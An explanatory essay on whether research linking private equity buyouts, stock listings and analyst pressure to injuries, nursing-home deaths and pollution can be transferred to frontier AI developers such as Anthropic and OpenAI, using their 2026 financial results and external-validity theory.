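# Whether safety evidence from buyouts and stock markets applies to AI developers

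## How do buyouts, stock markets and growth finance differ, and which of them pays for AI?

Economists have studied whether the way a company gets its money affects how much harm it does. They have measured injuries, patient deaths, pollution and product recalls at firms that private equity funds bought with borrowed money, and at publicly traded firms that had to meet analysts' profit forecasts. These measures of harm are called safety outcomes, as distinct from the money or time a firm spends on preventing harm. AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them), also have investors, but nobody has decades of records on the harm their products do. Applying the older findings to AI developers would be a transfer, which means using a finding about one group of firms to predict what happens in another. The reliability of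 a transfer depends on how similar the two groups are.

For most of their history, growth investors and cloud and chip suppliers funded the independent AI developers, which is a different kind of funding from the kind in those studies. That partly changed in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on the stock market in June and Anthropic followed in November.

### How a buyout works

In a buyout, a private equity fund buys a whole company, usually paying a large share of the price with borrowed money that the company itself must repay. The fund has a fixed life, normally ten years. Pension funds, endowments and insurers supply most of its money, and a specialist firm such as Blackstone or KKR runs it for a yearly fee of about 2 percent and a fifth of the profits.

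Suppose a maker of machine parts has $100 million left each year after its running costs, and a fund agrees to buy it for $1 billion. (For a company on the stock exchange, the fund typically has to offer 15 to 50 percent more than the current share price, according to Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*.) The fund puts up $300 million of its investors' money and borrows the other $700 million, so debt covers 70 percent of the price, within the typical range of 60 to 90 percent that Kaplan and Strömberg give. Leverage is the extent to which debt finances a firm. The $1 billion goes to the previous owners, and the company receives none of it. Yet the company now owes the $700 million, and the lenders have a claim on its assets and cash but none on the fund, as Strömberg and Thomann (2026) explain in *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance*.

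At 8 percent interest, the company pays its lenders $56 million in the first year. That leaves $44 million, ignoring tax, and in this example all of it goes to paying down the loan. The interest shrinks each year as the debt falls, and after five years the company owes about $442 million. If the fund then sells the company for the same $1 billion, the lenders take $442 million and the fund keeps $558 million, nearly double what it put in, although the company is worth no more than when the fund bought it. A buyer that had used only cash would have collected $500 million in earnings plus the $1 billion sale price, or one and a half times what it paid.

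The same arithmetic shows why a buyout might be bad for safety. Suppose the running costs include $20 million a year for inspecting and repairing machines. Cutting that programme raises yearly earnings from $100 million to $120 million. A buyer who pays ten times earnings, as the fund did, will then pay an extra $200 million for the company, provided the buyer doesn't notice the worn machines. Debt also leaves less room for a bad year. If earnings halve to $50 million, a company without debt can carry on, but the bought-out one can't cover its interest and has to find savings quickly or default. The fund, meanwhile, can't lose more than its $300 million.

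But buyers do inspect what they buy, and Strömberg and Thomann point out that private equity firms have a reputation to protect, which can make them care about harm to outsiders. They call the evidence on workers, customers and taxpayers mixed. Default is also rarer than the example might suggest. Of the 17,171 buyouts between 1970 and mid-2007 that Kaplan and Strömberg examined, 6 percent had ended in bankruptcy or reorganisation. Leaving out the most recent deals, they put the default rate at about 1.2 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for American companies that issue bonds. But 23 percent of the big 1980s buyouts of listed companies defaulted at some point.

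Besides adding debt, a buyout fund takes control of the company. It usually owns most of the shares, fills a small board with its own people and outside experts, and readily replaces managers. In one sample of large buyouts that Kaplan and Strömberg cite, a third of chief executives had left within 100 days and two thirds within four years. Managers who stay get a large stake, typically around 5 percent of the shares for the chief executive, which they cannot sell until the fund sells. The median holding period is about six years, and only 12 percent of buyouts end within two. The most common buyer is another company in the same industry, followed by another private equity fund. About one exit in seven is a stock-market listing.

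### What a stock exchange listing entails

A company lists when it offers shares to the public and lets anyone trade them on an exchange. In the United States, it must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including a prospectus that sets out its accounts and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus was 261 pages long, with about 80 pages on risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*.

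According to Strömberg and Thomann, a stock exchange mainly gives investors the freedom to sell their shares at low cost on any day. Strangers will only trade this way if they trust that insiders aren't cheating them, so the law requires regular disclosure and forbids trading on inside information. Investors who take a board seat learn things that restrict when they can trade, so large institutions tend to stay off boards. Anyone who builds up a big stake must also respect the rights of smaller shareholders. A listed company therefore usually has many owners, few of whom are close to its managers, whereas a bought-out company has a single owner in the boardroom.

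A company receives cash when it sells new shares. Later trading only moves money between investors. Shareholders earn a return by selling their shares, or from dividends and buybacks if the company can afford them. Those who held shares before the listing generally have to wait to sell. The Tech Portal reported that most of Anthropic's earlier holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and that the co-founders and largest holders must wait up to 365 days.

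A listed American company reports its results every quarter. Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts beforehand, and the profit they expect is the earnings target. For July to September 2026, analysts expected SpaceX to earn $1.57 billion, or 13 cents a share. It reported $4.4 billion, or 45 cents a share, and its shares rose in late trading (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Shares can still fall when a company beats the forecast. In August, in its first report as a listed company, SpaceX reported a loss less than half the size analysts had forecast (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream*), but the stock fell 11 percent (The Next Web, 2026, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

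### Growth equity and strategic partners

Growth equity is money paid for a minority stake in a fast-growing private company, without adding debt to the company. It sits between venture capital, which backs young firms, and buyouts, which take over mature ones. The biggest difference from a buyout is that a growth investor pays the company itself, which can spend the money on staff, equipment or computing. The fund in the example above paid the old owners instead, and the deal left the company with a debt. A growth investor gets the money back only by selling the stake later, to another investor or on the stock exchange, and so depends on the company becoming more valuable.

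Strömberg and Thomann note that many of the studies they review do not sharply separate buyouts from growth equity. A result labelled "private equity" may therefore include some deals of the kind that AI developers made, but probably few that closely resemble theirs, because growth funds usually prefer businesses that already make a profit.

OpenAI's latest fundraising is an extreme example of such a deal. In November 2026 it raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking as much as $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The Argentine site El Destape reported in *El gigante detrás de ChatGPT cerró un acuerdo multimillonario* that OpenAI had received about $11 billion so far and could raise $20 billion in total. It listed Coatue Management, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank, Sequoia Capital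 and a group from the United Arab Emirates among the investors. The previous round, in March, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

A strategic partner is an investor that also sells to, buys from or competes with the company. Nvidia has invested about $30 billion in OpenAI, which uses its chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, sells computing capacity to Anthropic, competes with it through the Gemini models, and owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's listing. Amazon also sells Anthropic computing capacity and owns a stake of similar size. Partners like these can gain both from a rise in the value of their shares and from the company's orders, so they may profit from an AI developer that never earns much itself, as long as it keeps buying from them.

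| | Buyout | Stock exchange listing | Growth equity and strategic partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the votes? | The fund, usually with a clear majority | Many shareholders, unless founders keep special shares | Mostly founders and earlier holders; new investors have a minority |
| Does the deal add debt? | Yes, usually 60 to 90 percent of the price, and the company owes it | No | Usually not, though some investors lend on terms that turn the loan into shares |
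| Which way does cash flow? | The price goes to the old owners, and the company then pays interest and repays the loan | Into the company when it sells new shares; out again if it pays dividends or buys shares back | Into the company |
| How do owners get paid? | By selling the whole company and keeping what is left after the debt | By selling shares on any trading day, and from dividends | By selling the stake later; partners also earn from sales to the company |
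| Over what period? | Typically three to seven years, inside a ten-year fund | No end date, but results every quarter | Usually until a listing or sale, with no fixed date |

### How AI developers stand in December 2026

None of the leading AI developers belongs to a buyout fund. Two gained public shareholders in 2026, two are parts of much older listed companies, and OpenAI is still private.

| AI developer | Ownership | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Operating result, July to September 2026 |
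|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since 19 November | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million |
| OpenAI | Private; expects to list in 2027 | About $10 billion | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, on the stock market since 12 June | $7.6 billion for SpaceX's whole AI unit | Profit for the unit |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Within Alphabet's accounts | Within Alphabet's accounts |
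| Meta's AI work | Part of Meta | Within Meta's accounts | Within Meta's accounts |

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest listing on record. Six chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Some earlier shareholders planned to sell in the same offering, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and the money from those sales goes to them, not to the company. The founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes.

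Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94.3 billion of that is a non-cash charge, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor lends $100 on such terms and the company's valuation then triples, the shares owed to the investor are worth $300, and the accounts record a $200 loss only because the company became more valuable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the prospectus, advises readers to treat the notes as shares already and ignore the "loss".

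The operating result, which compares revenue with the cost of running the business, is a better guide. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. Its operating loss over the nine months was $1.3 billion, which implies a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. Two costs explain most of the third-quarter swing. Anthropic had run short of computing capacity and bought $5 billion of it on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explained that the company also booked a $2 billion charge, again non-cash, for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion.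 The company's own adjusted figure, which excludes more items, was a profit of $2.5 billion.

Anthropic had not spent much of its investors' money either. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it has signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, worth about $895 billion over the coming years.

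OpenAI is loss-making, though here too the size of the loss depends on the measure. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while revenue rose by about half, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, repeated the *Wall Street Journal*'s judgement that the company was still far from profit. The adjusted third-quarter figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so the full operating loss was about $13.5 billion. OpenAI uses less cash than these losses suggest. In the first quarter it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only $3.7 billion in cash, and it held more than $73 billion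 in cash and securities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026).

These OpenAI figures are weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because OpenAI gave them to its investors and journalists then learned of them, whereas Anthropic had to file its accounts with the regulator. The two companies have also counted revenue differently, as Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes, so the $7 billion gap between them in the third quarter is only approximate.

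SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. The combined AI business, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion the previous year and lost about twice that, according to figures the investor Tunguz took from SpaceX's prospectus. The satellite internet service Starlink, which had $4.4 billion in operating income, helped to cover the loss. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) reports that the AI unit lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made a profit in the third. That profit is weak evidence of how xAI's own models are doing, because most of the unit's revenue came from renting out data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX as a whole spent $10 billion more than it took in during the third quarter because it was building more data centres.

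Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division do not need to raise their own funds. Alphabet and Meta have been on the stock market for years, and both pay for AI largely out of advertising income. The pressure of quarterly reporting falls on the whole company, and the AI laboratory is one of its many costs.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June and then put it off. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moved the date to 2027 (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He later told reporters that Wall Street's short-term expectations could clash with slowing down for safety, but that waiting too long could also do harm, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (2026, *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*). By November the company's president, Greg Brockman, was speaking of a 2027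 listing with some enthusiasm. Altman was in effect predicting that OpenAI would behave like the listed firms in the economists' studies. He knows the company well, but the explanation is also convenient, because a listing would have required OpenAI to publish losses of this size alongside Anthropic's.

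## What did the studies of buyouts and listed firms find about safety?

Some research on listed companies supports Altman's worry about Wall Street, but other findings point the opposite way. Workers got hurt less often after private equity funds bought listed companies and took them off the stock market, but patients died more often after funds bought nursing homes. Among listed companies, injuries were more common at firms that only just met their earnings targets and less common at firms that many analysts followed. The findings differ partly because economists measured different harms and partly because different people had to pay for them.

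### Injuries after buyouts

In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) followed 395 workplaces of 114 listed companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They used the logs that American employers must keep of every work injury needing more than first aid, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects each year from a large sample of workplaces. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size, in the same narrowly defined industry, that no fund had bought, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

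Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If injuries fall by two per 100 workers at a bought-out warehouse and by one at the comparison warehouses, economists attribute a fall of one to the buyout. The method assumes that injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the buyout. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups showed no obvious difference in trend before the buyouts.

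Before the buyouts, the workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison group, a drop of 11 to 15 percent. For an average workplace of 448 employees, that is about four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth, which fits a change in how people worked, since new routines take time to establish. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work or change their duties fell by 7 to 13 percent.

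Safety inspectors, who reach their own conclusions, also found fewer violations after the buyouts, which suggests that injury reports did not fall simply because workers feared for their jobs. In surprise inspections before the buyouts, inspectors found a violation about 60 percent of the time and a serious one 33 percent of the time. After the buyouts, the chance of any violation fell by 9 to 12 percent of its earlier level, and the chance of a serious one by 22 to 29 percent. The funds did not simply cut dangerous jobs either. Employment at the workplaces fell by about 13 percent, but it fell more where injuries had been rare. For example, an executive at Garden Ridge Pottery, a retail chain, told Cohn and his co-authors that its administrative staff shrank from 350 to 60 after its buyout in 2000.

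The sample included shops, warehouses and service businesses as well as factories. The improvement was statistically clearest in trade and services. The estimate for manufacturing was about as large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no change in injury rates after private equity funds bought companies that were already private. That sample had only 108 workplaces, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and the later version gives the result less prominence. Still, the difference in results between formerly listed and already private companies was itself mostly significant. If private equity funds were just better managers, both groups should have become safer.

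One explanation is that a buyout relieves a listed company of pressure from the stock market. Where more than 13 analysts had followed the company, injuries fell by about 1.7 per 100 workers, compared with 0.3 at other companies. Injuries also fell further where shareholders had traded in and out quickly, and where the accounts had shown signs that managers were making profits look better than they were. A former executive of the buyout firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson and Stowe said that a bought-out company's earnings were sometimes projected to fall for two years while it invested, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment." Cohn and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because companies with many analysts differ from those with few in other ways.

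The executives interviewed mostly credited closer monitoring. New owners added measures such as downtime, production variances and, in some cases, injuries to the scorecards that managers had to fill in. A partner at the fund that bought Garden Ridge worked a series of hourly-wage jobs at the company to see how it ran. Closer monitoring plausibly makes work safer, because a supervisor who tracks every stoppage will also notice the machine that keeps jamming and the shelf that staff have to climb to reach.

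The evidence that monitoring explains the fall in injuries is weaker than the evidence that injuries fell. Only a handful of executives spoke to the researchers, and people who ran or oversaw buyouts have a reason to describe them favorably. The statistics add little support. Injuries fell no further where the fund put its own people on the board, and on the main measure they didn't fall at all where the company changed its chief executive. Higher debt was weakly associated with a smaller improvement, but only for serious injuries.

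### Deaths in nursing homes

The result for nursing homes was the opposite. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, matched private equity deals to the records of Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people over 65. Their data cover about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. The 4.2 million patients were there for short stays, usually to recover after being in hospital. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days afterwards.

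The researchers compared the same homes before and after a buyout, allowing for trends in each local market, and found that the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent. But patients admitted after a buyout were less likely to have dementia or depression and needed less help with everyday tasks. Healthier patients should die less often, so a plain before-and-after comparison understates the harm.

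To get round this, Gupta and his co-authors used the fact that most people choose a nursing home close to where they live. Distance affects which home a patient enters, but it shouldn't affect how ill the patient is. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 patients who live near a bought-out home go there, compared with 40 of every 100 who live farther away. With 10,000 patients in each group, the nearer group has 2,000 extra admissions to that home. If the nearer group has 36 more deaths, and distance matters only through the choice of home, the extra admissions caused those deaths, at a rate of 1.8 per 100 of those admissions. The real estimate was about that size. Going to a private equity-owned home raised the death rate by 11 percent.

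The estimate therefore depends heavily on the distance method, which raises it from a 2 percent increase to an 11 percent one. The researchers found no link between distance and patients' recorded health, and no sign that death rates were already rising before the buyouts. The method measures the effect only on patients whose choice of home depends on distance, but a further analysis estimated a similar effect for the average patient. Some patients did slightly better in the bought-out homes.

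The estimated increase in mortality changed as the researchers revised the paper. An early version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10 percent increase and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. A July 2021 draft by Gupta and colleagues raised these estimates to 13 percent and 28,000. The researchers then narrowed the sample from about 18,300 nursing homes to the 12,400 that operate for profit, and the published article, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), reported an 11 percent increase. Both death totals are based on the earlier estimates, which the published one replaced.

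Changes in staffing partly explain the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient-day. The number of registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of treatment, rose, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients, whom the homes also kept longer, which brings in more Medicare money. The homes' scores on the government's five-star quality ratings fell, and more patients reported worse pain by the end of their stay.

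Gupta and colleagues attribute the harm to how nursing homes earn their money. Government programmes supply 75 percent of the average home's revenue. They pay a fixed amount per patient per day, roughly $515 from Medicare and $209 from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, regardless of the quality of care. Patients are often frail or confused and can't easily compare homes, and earlier research found that they respond weakly or not at all to the published star ratings. An owner who cuts nursing assistants' hours therefore saves money immediately and loses few customers. Consistent with this, the decline in quality came from homes that relied on Medicare for an above-average share of their revenue.

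| | Workplaces of listed companies that funds bought | Nursing homes that funds bought |
|---|---|---|
| Who was at risk? | Employees | Patients |
| Who pays the company? | Mostly private customers | Government programmes, for 75 percent of revenue |
| What does harm cost the owner? | Lost working days, higher insurance premiums, fines, lawsuits, staff who leave | Less, because the daily rate is the same for good and bad care |
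| Where did cuts in staff fall? | Mostly where injuries were already rare | On nursing assistants, who do most of the care |
| What happened to harm? | 11 to 15 percent fewer injuries | 11 percent more deaths |

The two studies are hard to compare because they count harm to different people. A fund could reduce back injuries among nursing-home staff and still neglect the residents. Studies of nursing homes also disagree. Gupta and his co-authors cite work on five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, although it did not look at deaths. They also cite a study that found private equity ownership increased the availability of nurses in homes with many local competitors and reduced it in homes with few. That result fits their explanation, since patients can go elsewhere when there is competition.

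### Quarterly targets and the analysts who set them

Listed companies, like those owned by private equity funds, can cut corners on safety. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Investigators found that managers under intense pressure to reduce costs had removed the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years, and that the valve's failure contributed to the accident.

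Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for the same behaviour on a smaller scale across American industry. A firm about to miss its earnings target by a cent can still try to close the gap before the quarter ends, for example by postponing training or pushing workers to produce more. A firm heading for a large miss can't close the gap, and one that will beat its target easily doesn't need to. Firms that end up exactly on target or a cent or two above it are therefore the most likely to have strained to get there. Even a small miss can sharply lower a firm's share price. When eBay missed its target by one cent in the fourth quarter of 2004, its shares fell 22 percent.

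Caskey and Ozel linked injury records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011 to the companies' earnings. They compared companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents with those that beat it by more, just missed it or missed it badly. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in companies that met or just beat the forecast and 3.69 in the others. After allowing for other differences, injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in the companies that met or just beat the forecast. Caskey and Ozel gave a single figure of about 12 percent in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, written for a general audience on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

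The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice. Among firms that just met their target, a 10 percent rise in output per employee came with roughly 1 percent more injuries than it did at other firms. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used discretionary spending as a proxy, which includes training and supervision but also much else. They found that injuries rose when this spending fell unusually far, but couldn't tell which cuts were responsible.

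Caskey and Ozel found that the link between targets and injuries was weaker at firms where an injury would have had worse consequences for managers. These were firms in heavily unionised industries, where unions negotiate and enforce safety rules; firms in states where claims raise insurance premiums more; and firms with large government contracts, because agencies may turn away bidders with poor safety records. All the firms compared were listed companies under the same kind of pressure, so differences between industries as unlike as warehousing and elderly care can't explain the results.

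Later researchers have reported similar patterns for other harms and kinds of pressure. One study listed by UCLA Anderson Review found that injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit if the share price falls. Another found that companies that narrowly met or missed their targets released 15 percent more toxic material into the environment.

Analysts put pressure on a company through their forecasts, but they also monitor it by reading its accounts, visiting its sites and questioning its managers in public. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) tested which effect is stronger. They compared the same regulator's injury records for the same years with the number of analysts following each company, using 31,336 yearly observations from 1,856 companies. Injury rates were 16.4 percent lower at companies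 at the 75th percentile of analyst coverage than at those at the 25th percentile.

Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, in which case heavily followed companies would have fewer injuries even if analysts did no monitoring. So Bradley and his co-authors looked at companies that lost an analyst because a brokerage firm closed or merged, which had nothing to do with the companies' own safety. Injuries at their workplaces then rose to 33.2 percent above those at similar workplaces whose companies had lost no analyst. The direction of this result is informative, but its size is hard to believe, because losing what is usually a single analyst appears to raise injuries by twice the difference between heavily and thinly followed companies.

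Even analysts who don't care about workers have a reason to ask about injuries, because injuries cost money and analysts want to predict profits. In January 2017, for example, a Morgan Stanley analyst praised the electronics maker TE Connectivity for cutting its rate of recordable injuries from 0.47 per 100 employees to 0.26 in four years. Companies with more analysts were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety, invested more in it, and discussed it more often in calls with investors. Analyst coverage seems to matter most where other oversight is weak, since its effect was larger in industries with weak unions and, in the published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, at companies with weak internal governance.

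Both results can be true of the same company. Bradley and colleagues found fewer injuries at companies followed by many analysts, even after accounting for whether a company had only just met its forecast. A company with twenty analysts could therefore be safer than average in most years but more dangerous than usual when it comes within a cent of their forecast.

The buyout study found that injuries fell most at the companies analysts had followed most closely. This is hard to reconcile with Bradley's reasoning, which implies that injuries should rise when a buyout ends analyst coverage. The most likely explanation is that the fund took over the analysts' job and did it better, because it had someone inside the company and a daily scorecard, while the analysts had a phone call every three months. No one has tested this directly.

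Two studies contradict the idea that analysts protect workers and the public. Adhikari (2016), in *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility*, also used brokerage closures and mergers and concluded that more analysts make companies less socially responsible. Abdulsalam, in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, a dissertation at the University of Oregon, found that companies treated employees better after losing an analyst because of a broker merger. Both studies measure something broader than injuries. Analysts may encourage spending on safety, which has a visible effect on costs, and discourage spending on benefits whose return they can't see.

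### Listed companies against private ones

Another way to judge the stock market's influence is to compare listed companies with private ones that no fund has bought. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and attributed the difference to scrutiny by journalists and regulators. Newspapers wrote more about the safety problems of listed companies, and when local papers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Regulators were also more likely to make unscheduled inspections of listed companies, and fined them more for the violations they found.

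In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, an earlier draft of an article published in 2020, Shive and Forster (2019) matched American emissions records from 2007 to 2016 to company accounts to compare listed, private equity-owned and independent private companies. After allowing for industry, state, size, debt and other features, independent private companies emitted about 33 percent less greenhouse gas than listed ones. In a second dataset limited to the heaviest emitters, the gap was 72 percent. Private equity-owned companies' emissions did not differ from those of listed companies.

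Shive and Forster chose greenhouse gases because cutting them usually costs a company money, while the company bears almost none of the worldwide damage they cause, so a manager who wants only to maximise profit has little reason to cut them. Among listed companies, emissions were higher where a measure of short-term investor pressure was higher, and lower where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where the board was larger. Shive and Forster take this as partial evidence that concerned owners can restrain pollution.

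I would treat the comparison with some caution.

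## What must hold for these findings to apply to an AI developer?

The effect of ownership on safety in these studies differs with the kind of firm and the kind of harm, so no single effect can be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

A finding has external validity if the causal relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments or outcomes change, according to a textbook definition used in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*. All four differ between a bought-out warehouse and an AI developer, including the treatment, because no buyout fund owns a leading AI developer.

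Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked what would have to be true to justify applying a finding to a new setting. Most writers on the subject instead list things that can go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites attacks on it.

### Weighting the result by type of firm

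Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a medical trial in Los Angeles. Doctors there estimate how well a treatment works at each age, and New York, where people are older on average, wants to know what it would do for its own residents. Age is an effect modifier, a feature that changes the size or direction of an effect. If the treatment works equally well for a 70-year-old in either city, New York can take the Los Angeles result for each age and weight it by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. In symbols:

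P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the type of person or firm, in this case the age group. P refers to the group that researchers studied, and P* to the new one. do(x) means that someone imposes the treatment, as in a trial, and Σ_z means adding up over all the types. The formula gives the chance of the outcome with the treatment, and subtracting the same sum without the treatment gives the effect. The effect in the new group is therefore the average of the effects in each type, weighted by each type's share of the new group.

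For buyouts, the treatment is the purchase by a fund, the outcome is the injury rate, and the types are companies that were listed before the buyout and companies that were already private. Injuries fell by 11 to 15 percent at the listed companies, so we can assume a fall of 13 percent for them and no change for the private ones. Cohn and colleagues started from a list of 285 buyouts of listed companies and 547 of private ones. If all these companies had been the same size and equally dangerous, the average effect would have been a fall of about 4 percent.

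| Who is bought? | Share formerly listed | Share already private | Predicted change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 832 companies on the list | 34% | 66% | 0.34 × (−13) + 0.66 × 0 = −4.4% |
| OpenAI, never listed | 0% | 100% | 0 × (−13) + 1 × 0 = 0% |
| Anthropic, listed since November | 100% | 0% | 1 × (−13) + 0 × 0 = −13% |

The predicted effect for an AI developer that was never listed is therefore zero, not minus 13. OpenAI is one such developer, so the buyout study is not evidence that private equity would make it safer.

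The near-zero effect at private companies is uncertain. Cohn and colleagues estimated 0.04 to 0.22 extra injuries per 100 workers after a buyout, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the usual margin of two standard errors runs from a fall of roughly 12 percent to a rise of roughly 15 percent. Weighting also can't correct a flawed original estimate. This one may be biased because funds choose which companies to buy, as Cohn and colleagues acknowledge, whereas Pearl and Bareinboim's example starts from a randomised trial.

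The prediction for Anthropic shows a bigger problem. It went from zero on 18 November to minus 13 percent the next day, when the shares began trading, although nothing about the work had changed. Being listed must be a proxy for something else, such as years of pressure from analysts and impatient shareholders.

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this difficulty with another version of their trial. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the doctors instead grouped patients by how well they spoke the language, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the treatment. New York's language scores differ from those in Los Angeles. If New Yorkers are the same age on average but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, it may not. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires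 knowing why the cities differ.

Whether a company is listed may also be a stand-in for how much short-term pressure it faces. A private AI developer that raises money every few months could face as much of that pressure as a listed company, and a listed developer whose founders hold most of the votes could face less.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains what weighting leaves out. Two groups can differ in how common a modifying feature is, in how strongly the feature changes the effect, and in whether the cause leads to the outcome at all. Weighting deals only with how common the feature is. A simple version of Khosrowi's equation shows why:

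effect = b + g × W

W is the modifying feature, b is the effect without it, and g is how much the feature adds. In the buyout study, let W be 1 for a company that more than 13 analysts followed and 0 for other companies. Then b is −0.26 injuries per 100 workers and g is −1.48, so the effect at heavily followed companies is −1.74. A private company has no stock analysts, so its predicted change is −0.26, which is close to the zero that Cohn and colleagues found in their separate sample of private companies. This gives some support to the idea that stock-market pressure matters. But using the equation for an AI developer requires b and g to be the same there, and counting the developer's analysts gives W without showing whether they are.

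Khosrowi's example of a difference in g comes from schools. Extra lessons might help struggling pupils in one place but embarrass them and lower their marks in another. Adjusting for the number of pupils in extra lessons would then push the prediction the wrong way.

### Firms and harms missing from the data

The formula needs an estimated effect for every type in the new group. If a type never occurred in the old data, there is no estimate for it, which is different from an estimate of zero.

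Cohn and colleagues excluded financial companies and franchises, and their main results cover only workplaces with at least 100 employees. Of their 395 workplaces, 40 were in the category closest to AI, which covers business equipment, telephones and television. The median company had sales of $391 million in the year before its buyout, and nine in ten had less than $3.2 billion. Anthropic took in more than five times that in a single quarter. At least nine in ten had positive cash flow, measured as profit plus depreciation, whereas OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a quarter.

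The zero for OpenAI therefore depends on treating it as an ordinary private company of the early 2000s. Additional assumptions could make up for the missing evidence. Pearl and Bareinboim allow for any feature to change the effect, but note that more findings can be transferred if one assumes, for example, that a cause always pushes in the same direction. Someone could assume that heavy debt never makes a company safer and apply that to a kind of company nobody has observed, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as the assumption.

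The evidence can also leave out relevant outcomes. In 2014, sprains, strains and tears made up 37 percent of the injuries that kept American private-sector workers off work for at least a day, according to official figures that Cohn and colleagues reproduce. Fires and explosions caused 0.1 percent. An injury rate therefore mostly reflects frequent, limited harms to a company's own staff, whereas much of the worry about frontier AI concerns rare and very large harm to outsiders, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon.

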